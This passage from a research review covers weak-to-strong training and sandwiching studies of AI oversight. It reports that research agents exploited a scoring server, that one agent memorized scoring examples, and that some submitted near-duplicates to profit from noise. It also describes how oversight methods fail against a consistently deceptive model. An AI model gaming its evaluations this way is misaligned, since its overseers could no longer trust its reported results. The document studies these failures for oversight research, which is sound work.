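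The experiment also lacks a control in which the strong model revises its answer without a critique. Jin and colleagues did test deliberately bad critiques, where possible reusing ones that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one. With 16 attempts on IFEval, the score was 77.8% without critiques, 88.0% with bad ones and 90.8% with ordinary ones. Most of the gain on IFEval therefore seems to come from having a second try. On GPQA Diamond, bad critiques removed the gain entirely, so the content of the critiques mattered more there.

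Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to work without the critic. For each word of an answer, training moves the prediction the model makes without the critique closer to the one it makes with the critique in view. On IFEval, Phi-4's average score rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. On 121 held-out science questions, the score of Qwen3-4B, with a 1.7-billion-parameter critic, rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but had fallen to 39.3% by the end of training.

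The training data included a critique only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct. This filtering required known correct answers, as did selecting correct solutions in the reasoning study. The experiment shows that weak critiques can be useful for training after filtering, but not that a weak critic can replace known correct answers.

### Comparing the four kinds of supervision

None of these studies changes the kind of supervision while keeping the models and the task the same. Their reference points differ too.

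| Supervision | Study | Reference point | Answer key used to select training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* | Supervisor and ceiling | No | PGR 0.02 on shifted images |
| Preferences | Tao and Li | Same student with human preferences | No | Reward 4.84 against 4.63 |
| Written answers | Somerstep and colleagues | Untuned strong model | No | Better style, worse content |
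| Written solutions | Shi and colleagues | Supervisor and ceiling | No | PGR 0.90 to 1.27 at the best thresholds |
| Written reasoning | *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* | Supervisor and student after reinforcement learning | Only for the higher figure | 0.58 or 0.94 of the gap |
| Critiques | Jin and colleagues | Same model before training | Yes | IFEval from 61.6% to 68.7% |

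These numbers can't be used to rank the four kinds of supervision. Even figures that look like PGR may not be comparable, because the choice of ceiling can greatly change the result. In the reasoning study, the weakly supervised Qwen2.5-Math-7B student scored 71.2%, which recovered 0.58 of the gap to a ceiling set by reinforcement learning. The same model scored 70.4% when fine-tuned on LIMO, a set of high-quality written solutions. Using that score as the ceiling would raise the PGR to 1.07.

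Despite these differences, the number of errors in the supervision often predicts little about how well the student does unless the kind of error is also known. Students did well with preference labels that were wrong when the options were nearly equal, and with flawed reasoning that had a useful structure. They did badly when a supervisor confidently stated false facts or labeled images it had not learned to recognize.

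A strong student usually does better when it decides more of what it learns, whether by weighting its supervisors, rewriting their answers, solving the problems they answered inconsistently or revising its own work. But a student that relies more on itself also follows its supervisor less. In the pirate experiment, the approximated confidence loss preserved nearly all of the student's knowledge but taught it very little of the behavior the supervisor was meant to teach, a failure that scoring only correct answers would not have revealed.

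## Testing small-model gains at production scale

A training method found with small models helps with oversight only if it also works on much larger ones. A study Anthropic published in April 2026 tested this. Anthropic's AI agents found methods that raised PGR from 0.23 to 0.97 for a pair of small Qwen models, whereas EleutherAI had found no addition that consistently helped its own pair. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

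### The models and the data

Wen and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the weak supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the strong student, partly because the pair has a wide performance gap and trains quickly. The student is eight times larger and from a newer generation of Qwen models, so size alone does not explain the gap.

The team built three yes-or-no datasets. Each has separate training data for the supervisor and the student, and two test sets. One test set resembles the training data, and the other uses different sources or harder problems.

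| Task | Training data and similar test | Different test |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the better of two chatbot responses | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Judge solutions to mathematics problems | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME competition problems from 2024 and 2025 |
| Judge solutions to programming problems | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

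Wen and colleagues also tried to remove clues that would let a model score well without doing the task. In the programming data, for example, correct and incorrect solutions are equally common at every difficulty level, so a model can't predict correctness from difficulty alone. The agents searched for methods only on the chat data, which the team found the hardest to solve through shortcuts. The team held out the mathematics and code data to test whether the methods transferred.

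### The search for better methods

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on the chat data. These were naive fine-tuning, training only on confident weak labels, an unsupervised method that starts from the student's own untrained answers, and training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor. The best of the four reached a PGR of 0.23.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, where it could write code, train models and submit predictions to a server that returned a PGR score. The agents shared their findings on a forum and could reuse each other's code. In five days they reached a PGR of 0.97. Computing and model use cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. The agents also found ways to exploit the scoring setup, and Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

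The jump in PGR from 0.23 to 0.97 is a poor measure of how agents compare with human researchers. The people tuned existing methods, while the agents started from working versions of those methods, could invent new ones, and worked for about 800 hours in total. Humans also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting suggestion, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. Without these suggestions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and reached a PGR a little below 0.7, just under three times the human result.

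Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail.

| Method | How it works | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency search with evolution strategy | Finds verdicts that stay the same when the two responses swap places | 0.93 |
| EM posterior | Combines each weak label with the student's own prediction | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | Keeps the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit the student's representations | 0.75 |
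| MDL curriculum | Trains on the supervisor's most confident half, then on everything | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Softens the labels of examples from which the student learns little | 0.62 |

The best of the five methods starts without the weak labels. It shows the student each pair of responses in both orders and looks for a direction in the student's activations that gives the same verdict either way. This direction may separate better responses from worse ones, but it doesn't indicate which end is "better", so the method picks the orientation that agrees with most of the weak labels. It then trains the student mainly on examples where the direction and the weak labels agree. Next it tries small random changes to the student's weights and moves the weights towards those that make its verdicts confident and independent of the order. Finally, it averages the predictions of 16 students trained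 this way.

Much of the information in this method comes from the strong model itself. Wen and colleagues deliberately allowed this, and considered methods that elicit a strong model's abilities "with or without leveraging generalization". Their PGR therefore measures how much of the gap any method can recover without training on correct labels, while OpenAI's mostly measured how well students generalize from weak labels. Averaging 16 students may also raise PGR regardless of label quality, if the ceiling is a single model with ordinary fine-tuning.

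The MDL curriculum is surprising because it is so simple. It trains for two epochs on the half of the examples where the supervisor is most confident, then for three epochs on all of them at half the learning rate. The researchers also tuned several methods by hand, including one similar to the first phase that trains only on confident labels, but none scored above 0.23. Either the second phase matters a great deal, or some of the curriculum's 0.68 score comes from fitting the method to the test set.

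### Transfer to mathematics and code

Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods from the chat data to the other two datasets. They could retune settings but not add or remove parts of a method. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The code result was still about double the best result from the hand-tuned methods. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code.

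Wen and colleagues say the second method failed because it relied heavily on the student's answers before any training, and those answers were much less accurate on code than on mathematics. Every method that lets a student correct its supervisor has some version of this problem, because the corrections are limited by what the student already knows and can express.

These results are better evidence than the score on the chat data because the agents had not developed the two methods on mathematics or code. They may still be somewhat too high if the researchers used PGR on the new datasets to choose the settings. They also come from the same two Qwen models, so they show that the methods transfer between tasks, but not whether they would work with another supervisor or student.

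### How the EM posterior corrects labels

The production trial tested the EM posterior, which had a PGR of 0.78, not the method that reached 0.97. Anthropic's announcement describes the tested method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the EM posterior in their technical post.

EM (expectation-maximization) is a standard technique for problems with hidden quantities, which here are the correct labels. It alternates between estimating those quantities and refitting a model that depends on them. The agents' version has five steps.

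1. **Get a prior from the strong model.** The untrained student chooses between responses A and B, with several prompt wordings and in both orders. Each answer gives a margin, the log probability of A minus the log probability of B. The margins determine a prior probability that A is better.
2. **Estimate the supervisor's error rates.** For each example, the method estimates how likely the supervisor is to output 1 if the correct label is 1, and how likely if it is 0. These rates depend on features such as the supervisor's confidence and how much the student's margin varies between wordings.
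3. **Combine the two.** Bayes' rule turns the prior and the weak label into a posterior, an updated probability that the correct label is 1.
4. **Train the student on the posteriors.** They serve as soft labels, after an adjustment that keeps confident ones sharp and makes uncertain ones softer.
5. **Repeat.** The trained student's predictions replace those of the untrained model, and the method recomputes the error rates and posteriors. It does this twice.

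For a single example, Bayes' rule gives

posterior = prior × P(weak label | 1) / [prior × P(weak label | 1) + (1 − prior) × P(weak label | 0)]

where P(weak label | 1) is the probability that the supervisor gives this label when the correct label is 1.

Suppose the supervisor outputs 1 on 60% of the examples whose correct label is 1, and on 30% of those whose correct label is 0. It therefore outputs 0 on 40% of the first group and 70% of the second. Now suppose it labels an example 0, but the student gives label 1 a prior of 0.7. The posterior for label 1 is

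0.7 × 0.4 / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.28 / 0.49 ≈ 0.57

This is above 0.5, so the label changes from 0 to 1. If the student's prior were 0.5, favoring neither label, the posterior would be 0.20 / 0.55, or about 0.36. The label would stay at 0, though with less certainty.

With these error rates, the student can overturn a label of 0 only if its prior is above about 0.64, and a label of 1 only if its prior is below about 0.33. The method can also make labels worse, because a student that is confident but wrong overturns correct labels.

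### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues applied the EM posterior to Claude Sonnet 4, using preference data on the helpfulness of chat responses and Anthropic's production training system. Their best configuration improved the held-out evaluation score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Because this was the best of the configurations they tried, 0.5 is probably an overestimate. They don't report supervisor and ceiling scores, so the gain can't be converted to PGR.

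They attribute the result to the first step, in which the model chose between A and B with margins too small to correct many labels. In the example above, priors between 0.33 and 0.64 never overturn a label. If nearly all of a model's priors fall in that range, the student trains on softened versions of the supervisor's verdicts, and the method is almost the same as naive fine-tuning.

Small margins also interfere with the second step. The method has no correct labels for calculating the supervisor's error rates, so it estimates them by fitting the pattern of weak labels. Suppose the supervisor outputs 1 on 60% of examples whose correct label is 1 and on 30% of those whose correct label is 0. If the student's prior is 0.9 on some examples and 0.1 on others, these rates imply that the supervisor will output 1 on 57% of the first group and 33% of the second, and the method can check the data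 for this difference. If every prior is 0.5, the same rates imply 45% for all examples. Rates of 80% and 10%, which describe a good supervisor, also imply 45%, as do rates of 45% and 45%, which describe a useless one, so this simplified version of the method can't distinguish between these supervisors.

Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit the model's knowledge, and that a better approach might succeed. They asked only for a single-token choice between A and B, without letting the model reason first or comparing the probabilities it gives to longer continuations. Their explanation is plausible, since Claude Sonnet 4 is far more capable than the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on which the method worked. But the margins could also have been small because the responses were close in quality, as Tao and Li found for many of the pairs on which their small model and the crowd workers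 disagreed. Letting the model reason first and checking whether its margins grow and match expert judgments would help to distinguish the two explanations.

One trial of one method can't show that gains seen in small models generally disappear at production scale. Because so much changed between the two settings, trying the method on a series of open models of increasing size would help identify the cause of the failure.

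Searching on small models can also miss methods that work only on large ones. Most of the agents' attempts to use reinforcement learning or examples in the prompt failed on the small Qwen models, but Wen and colleagues think such methods might work on more capable ones. The EM posterior was a promising candidate for a larger model because OpenAI's log-confidence loss, which also relies on the student's own predictions, helped the largest students most.

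### Overfitting through repeated scoring

The agents never had the test labels in their sandboxes, but they could request as many scores as they wanted, and each score revealed a little about the correct answers. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set was in effect a validation set, so the scores on it are likely to be too high.

Part of the problem is luck. If 100 methods are equally good and their measured PGRs have independent errors with a standard error of 0.05, the best score will be about 0.13 too high on average. With 1,000 methods, it will be about 0.16 too high. These errors are far too small to explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97.

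Repeated scoring can do more damage when earlier scores shape later submissions. For example, among 500 sets of random answers to a test with 1,000 yes-or-no questions, about half will score above 50%, by an average of only 1.3 percentage points. But if someone keeps those 250 sets and takes a majority vote on each question, the vote will be right on about 65% of the test. On new questions it will be right half the time. The extra 15 points come entirely from using the scores to choose which sets to keep.

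This example shows why hiding the labels isn't enough. We can't use it to measure how much of the 0.97 is overfitting, because the agents' submissions were not random. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions didn't help much either. A limit prevented gaming only when it was as strict as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours. At any practical limit, the agents used their submissions more carefully and the same problems appeared.

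Including test data from other sources also did not help enough. The agents' PGR on the chat data already covered both test sets, so the agents were optimizing for both. On mathematics and code, methods that exploited patterns in the training data also did well on the test set meant to differ from it, apparently because that set contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend searching on several datasets and then testing the results on entirely new ones. Anthropic gives similar advice to others who run such experiments.

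A method that keeps accumulating special tricks may be overfitting. The agents' methods grew more complex at first, but later PGR kept rising while complexity stayed about the same. This is mildly reassuring, although a simple method can also benefit from many rounds of scoring.

Other research with AI agents has had the same problem. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), agents wrote programs to detect and divide passages in recordings of Quran recitation. Given the same instructions, one agent kept its method general even when that lowered its score, while another memorized the examples used for scoring. Each agent behaved consistently across all its runs, so the risk of overfitting depends on the agent as well as the test. In Arcadia Impact's *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, some agents submitted near-duplicates of the same work to benefit from noise in the scores.

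*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement, in which agents search using a development set and a separate test set is used only to decide whether to accept a change or to validate the final result. This greatly reduces how often the test set influences the search, but frequent decisions about changes would still make it less independent of the search. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, their follow-up to the April study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner switched the target from weak-to-strong training to failures that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception, and hid one benchmark for each failure from the agents.

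New datasets reduce overfitting, but someone still has to decide which datasets would be convincing. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* treats the April study as an early stage of automation, in which agents optimize a metric and people judge whether the results hold outside the experiment. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) says that designing the metrics is often the hardest part of empirical alignment research.

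### Rerunning the released code

Wen and colleagues released their datasets, baseline methods and agent setup. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an independent rerun, so the 0.97 figure and the transfer results rest on the original team's work.

Repeating the whole search could cost about as much as the original $18,000 and might lead to different methods. Testing a method the agents have already found is much cheaper. Anyone repeating the search needs to isolate the agents properly, because the simplest way to run one on a local machine may give it access to the correct labels, according to SourcePulse's *automated-w2s-research*, a summary of the code's documentation. The code also supports running agents in containers or on rented cloud machines.

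The MDL curriculum would be a good place to start because it needs little code and its reported PGR is about three times the best hand-tuned result. Researchers could rerun it with all settings fixed in advance and several random seeds, then score it once on preference data that the agents never used. A second run with a different pair of open models, such as EleutherAI's, would test whether the gain depends on the two Qwen models.

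## Sandwiching experiments with human participants

Weak-to-strong experiments have no human participants, so they can't show how well people judge a model's answers. In a follow-up to the first sandwiching experiment, Recchia and colleagues tested whether people who question a model, or check its answer online, do better than they would by believing it. They used OpenAI's proprietary GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rather than small open models, though their budget was modest by the standards of AI labs. Most of the money probably went to participants, who were paid about £3,500 in the first study and $90,000, before bonuses, in the second. Small-model versions of sandwiching avoid this cost by replacing the person with a program or another model.

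### Beating the model without checking it

In the original experiment, people with an assistant outscored both the assistant alone and people working alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that strategies such as cross-examining the assistant had helped. Recchia and colleagues pointed out that a simpler strategy can produce the same result, in which people answer the questions they know and accept the model's answers to the rest without judging them.

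Suppose a person knows the answers to 20 of 100 two-choice questions, and the model is right 75% of the time, both on those 20 and on the other 80. If the person answers the 20 and accepts the model's answers to the other 80, they get 20 plus 60 right, for a score of 80%. The model alone would score 75%, and the person alone, guessing on the 80, would score about 60%. The person and model together therefore score higher than either does alone, even though the person hasn't evaluated any of the model's arguments.

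The five-point lead over the model comes entirely from questions the person can answer and the model gets wrong. If a later model gets those five questions right, it scores 80% by itself and the person adds nothing. It still makes 20 mistakes, all on questions where the person accepts its answer. The gain from this strategy therefore disappears once a model can correctly answer every question its overseer can, which is the situation scalable oversight has to deal with.

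By a rough estimate, deference could account for the whole gain on MMLU. Bowman and colleagues' participants scored 57.2% alone on four-option questions. If they guessed at random whenever they didn't know, they knew about 43% of the answers. The model, asked directly, also scored 57.2%. Accepting its answers to the remaining 57% of questions would have given participants 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%, close to the 75.4% they actually scored with the assistant. This estimate favors deference because it assumes that people always recognize what they know, and that the model does as well on the questions people don't know as on the others. People and models probably find many of the same questions hard.

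### Conversation length in the original data

Recchia and colleagues looked for signs of deference in the transcripts of the original experiment and of a replication that Bowman's team had run with a stronger model. The table gives the average number of messages a participant sent before answering.

| Data | Before correct answers | Before wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, original | 4.52 | 5.60 |
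| MMLU, replication | 3.61 | 5.80 |
| QuALITY, original | 4.53 | 4.54 |
| QuALITY, replication | 4.35 | 4.59 |

Each row covers about 400 answers. On MMLU, correct answers tended to follow shorter conversations than incorrect ones, and this difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = .013 in the original data and below .001 in the replication). In the original data, accuracy was highest when participants sent no messages. On QuALITY, the differences were small enough to be noise.

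Deference would produce the MMLU pattern, because people who trust the model need to ask it only once, and only when they don't already know the answer. If careful questioning had been the main source of the gains, we might expect longer conversations to have helped.

But hard questions could produce the same pattern. A participant who finds a question difficult will probably send more messages about it and is also more likely to get it wrong, even if the extra messages help. The averages also fit poorly with pure deference, since someone who just accepted the model's answers would not send four or five messages. Participants' high accuracy when they sent no messages is good evidence that they used their own knowledge, but it doesn't show what they did when they lacked it. Randomly limiting how many messages participants could send would separate the effect of questioning from the effect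 of difficulty.

The deference explanation also doesn't account for the gain on QuALITY. Recchia and colleagues note that participants had no time to read the stories in full, so they could rarely have known the answers already, but they could ask the assistant for a quotation and search the story to confirm it. This gain is therefore better evidence that people can check a model's work, at least when they have the source.

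### Study 1: questioning the model

For their first study, Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that participants would know little about: contract law, evidence law, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. They recruited 192 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person answered four two-choice questions, one per subject. The model had answered three of the four correctly when the researchers asked it directly beforehand, so anyone who always accepted those answers would score 75%.

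Participants gave a probability for each option, questioned the model for as long as they liked, and then gave new probabilities. They could not search the web. Their instructions included a warning that the model was usually, but not always, right, and tips from the original experiment, such as restarting the conversation to see whether the model would contradict itself. The median time per question was about seven minutes.

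The 2025 paper's introduction to this study mentions gpt-4-0613, but its methods section and appendix say that participants talked to gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, an early version of the model behind ChatGPT. The version published in 2026 confirms that participants used the GPT-3.5 model.

Participants answered 55% of questions correctly before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. The model alone scored 75%, which was significantly higher than 71%, so participants would have done better by accepting its direct answers every time.

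Participants scored 55% unaided on two-choice questions, which suggests that they knew only about a tenth of the answers. If they had answered those themselves and accepted the model's answers to the rest, they would have scored about 77%. They averaged 71%, partly because they also rejected correct answers. That average implies that they failed to favor the right option on about 100 of the 576 questions the model had answered correctly.

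The other 192 questions, one per participant, tested whether people could catch an error. Participants chose the right option on 72 of them. Recchia and colleagues read those 72 conversations and found that in 20 the model had supported the correct answer this time, so there was no error to catch. In another 12, the participant got the answer right through a lucky mistake, already knew it, broke the rules by using an outside source, or learned nothing useful from the model. In the remaining 40, about one in five of the model's original errors, people got the right answer by exposing contradictions or piecing together information from several questions.

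Those 40 cases show that questioning a model can work. But the method depends on the model contradicting itself, and Recchia and colleagues expect it to fail against a model that is consistently wrong or competently deceptive. The comparison with 75% is also inexact, because the model changed its answer in 20 cases, so someone who deferred to it during the conversation might not have scored exactly 75%.

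Before the conversation, half of the participants read two short arguments written by the model, one for each option. This group scored 73% and the others scored 69%, a difference too small to rule out chance. But on the questions that the model had first answered wrongly, participants who read both arguments were clearly more accurate (p < .001). These were only a quarter of the questions, so the improvement had a small effect on the total score. The researchers had not planned this second comparison, so a new experiment needs to confirm it.

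Reading both arguments also made people more cautious about the model's answers. The model was usually right, so this caution gave them worse Brier scores (a measure of how far stated probabilities are from the truth) than the group without arguments. The gap would probably shrink or reverse with a less reliable model.

The researchers also told half of the participants about a £6 bonus for questioning strategies that worked when a model imitated them. To earn it, a participant's strategy had to raise GPT-3.5's accuracy on 72 new questions from 75% to 85%. The offer had no detectable effect on participants' accuracy. The best strategy reached 84.9%. It used unusually long conversations, which seem to have helped mainly by getting the model to reconsider its answer.

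### Study 2: checking the model's answer online

The second study gave people more time, better pay and access to the web. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The topics were similar, except that surgery and Lojban translation replaced medicine and Lojban grammar. The researchers reworded the questions so that a search wouldn't turn up the originals.

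For each question, participants gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a second probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI tools, and gave a final probability. This is a form of open consultancy, in which a model chooses an answer and argues for it to a less capable judge. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, but participants again knew only that most were right.

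Half the participants also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research. For one Lojban question, GPT-4 suggested looking up the exact meanings of the two words that differed between the options. The table compares each group's accuracy, in per cent, with the accuracy in the first study.

| Condition | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 55 | 73 |
| Model's help | 69 | 74 |
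| Model's help, plus both arguments (Study 1) or research questions (Study 2) | 73 | 73 |
| Always accepting the model's direct answer | 75 | 75 |

The research questions brought no overall benefit. In the first wave of 67 participants, the group that received them did slightly worse (72% against 74%). This difference disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers paid $15 for each correct answer and changed some of the instructions. The quality of the research questions may partly explain the lack of benefit. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, subject experts judged only 39% of its research questions likely to lead a non-expert in a helpful direction.

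The 73% accuracy without AI help comes from a separate group of ten people who researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. Their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, so the average has a standard error of about four points. Still, this average suggests that web research alone was about as accurate as GPT-4. If their errors had been unrelated, at least one would have been right on about 93% of questions. Participants who had both GPT-4's answer and the web achieved none of this potential gain.

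One possible reason is that online research raised the average probability participants gave to GPT-4's answer being correct, even when it was wrong. This happened in both groups and both waves, including the wave that paid a bonus for accuracy. One participant who became more confident in a wrong answer had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Another checked whether each finding matched the model's answer and took the matches as support.

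Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements. Someone who looks up those statements will find support for most of them, and may become more confident in the conclusion without testing the faulty step.

Research helped somewhat, because confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. But someone who weighs good evidence correctly should, on average, become less confident in a wrong answer after researching it. Alternatively, the evidence itself may have been misleading. GPT-4 learned from the web, so the questions it got wrong may be ones on which easily found pages are misleading. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to research the same questions without seeing the model's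 answer, and a separate group of ten is too small for that.

Research on misinformation suggests that the effect occurs in some cases but not all. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) found across five experiments that looking up false claims can make people believe them more. By contrast, the 104 participants in *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* found misleading videos less credible after searching the internet. Corrections of popular health myths are easy to find, but there may be no page that refutes a wrong answer about surgery or Lojban.

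### Accepting the model's answer as a baseline

These results led Recchia and colleagues to recommend a harder test for oversight methods. Many earlier experiments compared debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers before a less capable judge, with ordinary consultancy. In ordinary consultancy, researchers assign the consultant a side, and it argues for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always agrees with the consultant scores only 50%, so debate can beat consultancy without being better than trusting the model's own answer.

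Open consultancy removes this advantage. If a model is right 75% of the time, a judge who always agrees with it scores 75%, and a useful oversight method should score higher. In both versions of their paper, Recchia and colleagues say they know of no published test with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant in which an oversight method beat open consultancy.

Overall accuracy can still mislead, because it mostly reflects the questions the model gets right. An overseer who accepts every answer from a model that is right 95% of the time scores 95% but catches none of its errors. Reporting accuracy separately for the model's right and wrong answers shows whether people are correcting the model or copying it. Both arguments in Study 1 seemed useful only when accuracy was separated this way.

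*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) shows that a consultant can also strengthen beliefs people already hold. Participants judged claims about COVID-19. The researchers recruited both people who accepted the scientific consensus and people who were skeptical of it. Debate led to more accurate judgments than consultancy, which often reinforced people's initial views whether or not they were correct. Because the study compared debate with consultancy, it doesn't show that debate is more accurate than accepting a model's own answer.

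### Showing people evidence instead of answers

Showing people only the model's evidence may help if seeing its answer first biases them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Participants judged whether sentences written by Gemini models were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences. But on the 280 where it was least confident, it was right on 60.5%, while a majority vote of unaided people was right on 71.3%.

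The team then showed participants different parts of the fact-checker's output. When participants saw its verdict with its reasoning or confidence, they relied on it too much and did worse on sentences it had misjudged. Showing arguments for both verdicts avoided this problem but didn't improve accuracy. Search results and quotations without a verdict worked best. They helped people when the fact-checker was right and didn't harm them when it was wrong.

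Using the AI fact-checker's verdict where it was confident, and the majority vote of people with this evidence elsewhere, raised accuracy on all sentences to 91.3%, higher than always using the AI's verdict. This figure may be slightly too high, because the team chose the confidence cut-off partly by how well it worked on the same sentences. The method also requires an AI whose confidence is informative, because that confidence determines when to ask people.

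Two studies from 2026 had less success with a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini on reading, factual, reasoning and deception-detection questions. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items, which caps what people's own answers could add. Choosing between the human and model answers by confidence raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%, because the model's confidence was a poor guide to its errors.

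*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items related to AI oversight. People were right and Anthropic's Sonnet model was wrong on 12.7% of the items. The questions and models differ from those of Xu and colleagues, so comparing the two percentages doesn't show whether the overlap between human and AI knowledge is growing. Both percentages also include lucky guesses, so they overstate how often people know something the model doesn't.

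All three studies measured how AI help changed people's accuracy, separately for questions the AI answered correctly and incorrectly. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Study | What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Search results and quotations | +8.0 | +2.5 |
| Xu and colleagues | Two candidate answers with explanations | +17.4 | +5.3 |
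| Shi, Christ and colleagues | Up to three candidate answers with reasons | +7.3 | −16.1 |
| Shi, Christ and colleagues | Smaller subtasks, most with answers filled in | +11.5 | −14.4 |

The two gains in the last column are small enough to be chance, so none of these forms of help clearly made people better at correcting the AI. In the study by Shi, Christ and colleagues, people corrected 36.7% of Sonnet's errors without candidate answers but only 20.6% with them, while their overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. Their accuracy at recognizing detailed unsafe plans for AI agents fell from 89.7% to 81.2%. The researchers didn't design these comparisons to isolate the effect of assistance, but the results fit Recchia and colleagues' second study, where seeing an answer made people more confident in it.

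People can sometimes correct an AI that is more accurate than they are. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked each requirement for a court to rule against someone who had not responded to a lawsuit. Unaided, they were less accurate than the AI assistant on every requirement. With its help, they generally outperformed it and caught most of its mistakes. Checking one requirement at a time may be easier than judging a whole legal argument, much as QuALITY participants could confirm a quotation more easily than MMLU participants could confirm a fact.

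How much help people need also changes with practice. Jain and colleagues repeated their experiment with more experienced participants, whose unaided accuracy on all sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1%. The evidence that had helped before no longer made a measurable difference. Showing the fact-checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now lowered accuracy on the sentences where the fact-checker was least confident.

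## Sandwiching experiments with models or programs as the overseer

Sandwiching experiments with people are slow. A single question can take a participant tens of minutes, and researchers usually need several weeks to design a procedure, pilot it and collect enough answers for a reliable average. In artificial sandwiching, a weaker language model replaces the person, and the same test takes a few hours. The weak model judges a stronger one, as in a weak-to-strong experiment, but it gets help first.

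### Why the overseer and the assistant need different aims

A model can be a weak overseer because, for example, it is a small model judging a debate on MMLU questions, or because it can read only a short stretch of text and has to question another model about a long document. The task can be one that people find easy, as long as the weak model can't do it alone. But to stand in for a person, the weak model must still be able to follow an argument and ask sensible questions.

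Giving the two models different aims is harder. If developers trained both to answer as well as they can, the small model should copy the large one's answers. The experiment would then reward the same deference that may partly explain people's success in the human experiments.

Researchers can create a conflict on purpose by having one of two models in a debate argue to the judge for the wrong answer, or by using an assistant that sometimes gives bad advice, such as a strong chess program that recommends a poor move on some turns. If the poor moves are random, however, the weak player faces only the ordinary statistical problem of learning from a noisy signal. A program trained to lose in subtle ways would make a better test, because its bad moves would look reasonable to a weak player.

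The overseer can also know something that the assistant doesn't. A person who orders a website knows what it is for, even if they don't know how to build it. An experimenter can imitate this by writing a goal into the small model's prompt and hiding it from the large model, which then has to find out the goal. This problem doesn't arise with multiple-choice questions, since the goal is always to pick the right option.

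### An early test with two GPT-3 models

In a 2023 hackathon project, two participants automated the original sandwiching experiment by replacing the person with text-curie-001, one of OpenAI's smaller models at the time. It questioned the much more capable text-davinci-003 about 163 MMLU items, with instructions meant to draw out honest answers. The participants tried two questioning techniques and got a negative result.

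This is weak evidence about the techniques. With 163 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a modest gain. The answer letters were also sometimes missing from the five most likely next tokens, which may have contributed to the poor result. One of the hackathon's judges wondered whether a more capable model would do better in the person's role. Later experiments tried a range of overseers.

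### Debate in front of weaker judges

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind had Gemini Pro 1.5 supply the arguments and compared four models as judges: Gemma 7B (an open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. These models are now several generations old, but their range of ability helps show what a judge needs.

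The team drew 128 two-choice questions from each of nine tasks. In three of the tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not, and a program checked their quotations from it. In five others, which included mathematics, logic and science questions, the debaters and the judge had the same information, so the judge's only disadvantage was lower ability. The ninth task used images.

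Debate led to more accurate verdicts than ordinary consultancy, but that is an easy baseline to beat, so Kenton and colleagues also had each judge answer the questions without help. On the tasks with a hidden article, every judge except Gemma 7B did better with debate than without help, but judges did better still when they could read the article. The table shows the results for the five text tasks on which everyone had the same information.

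| Judge | Accuracy after a debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = .037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (p = .1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Lower |

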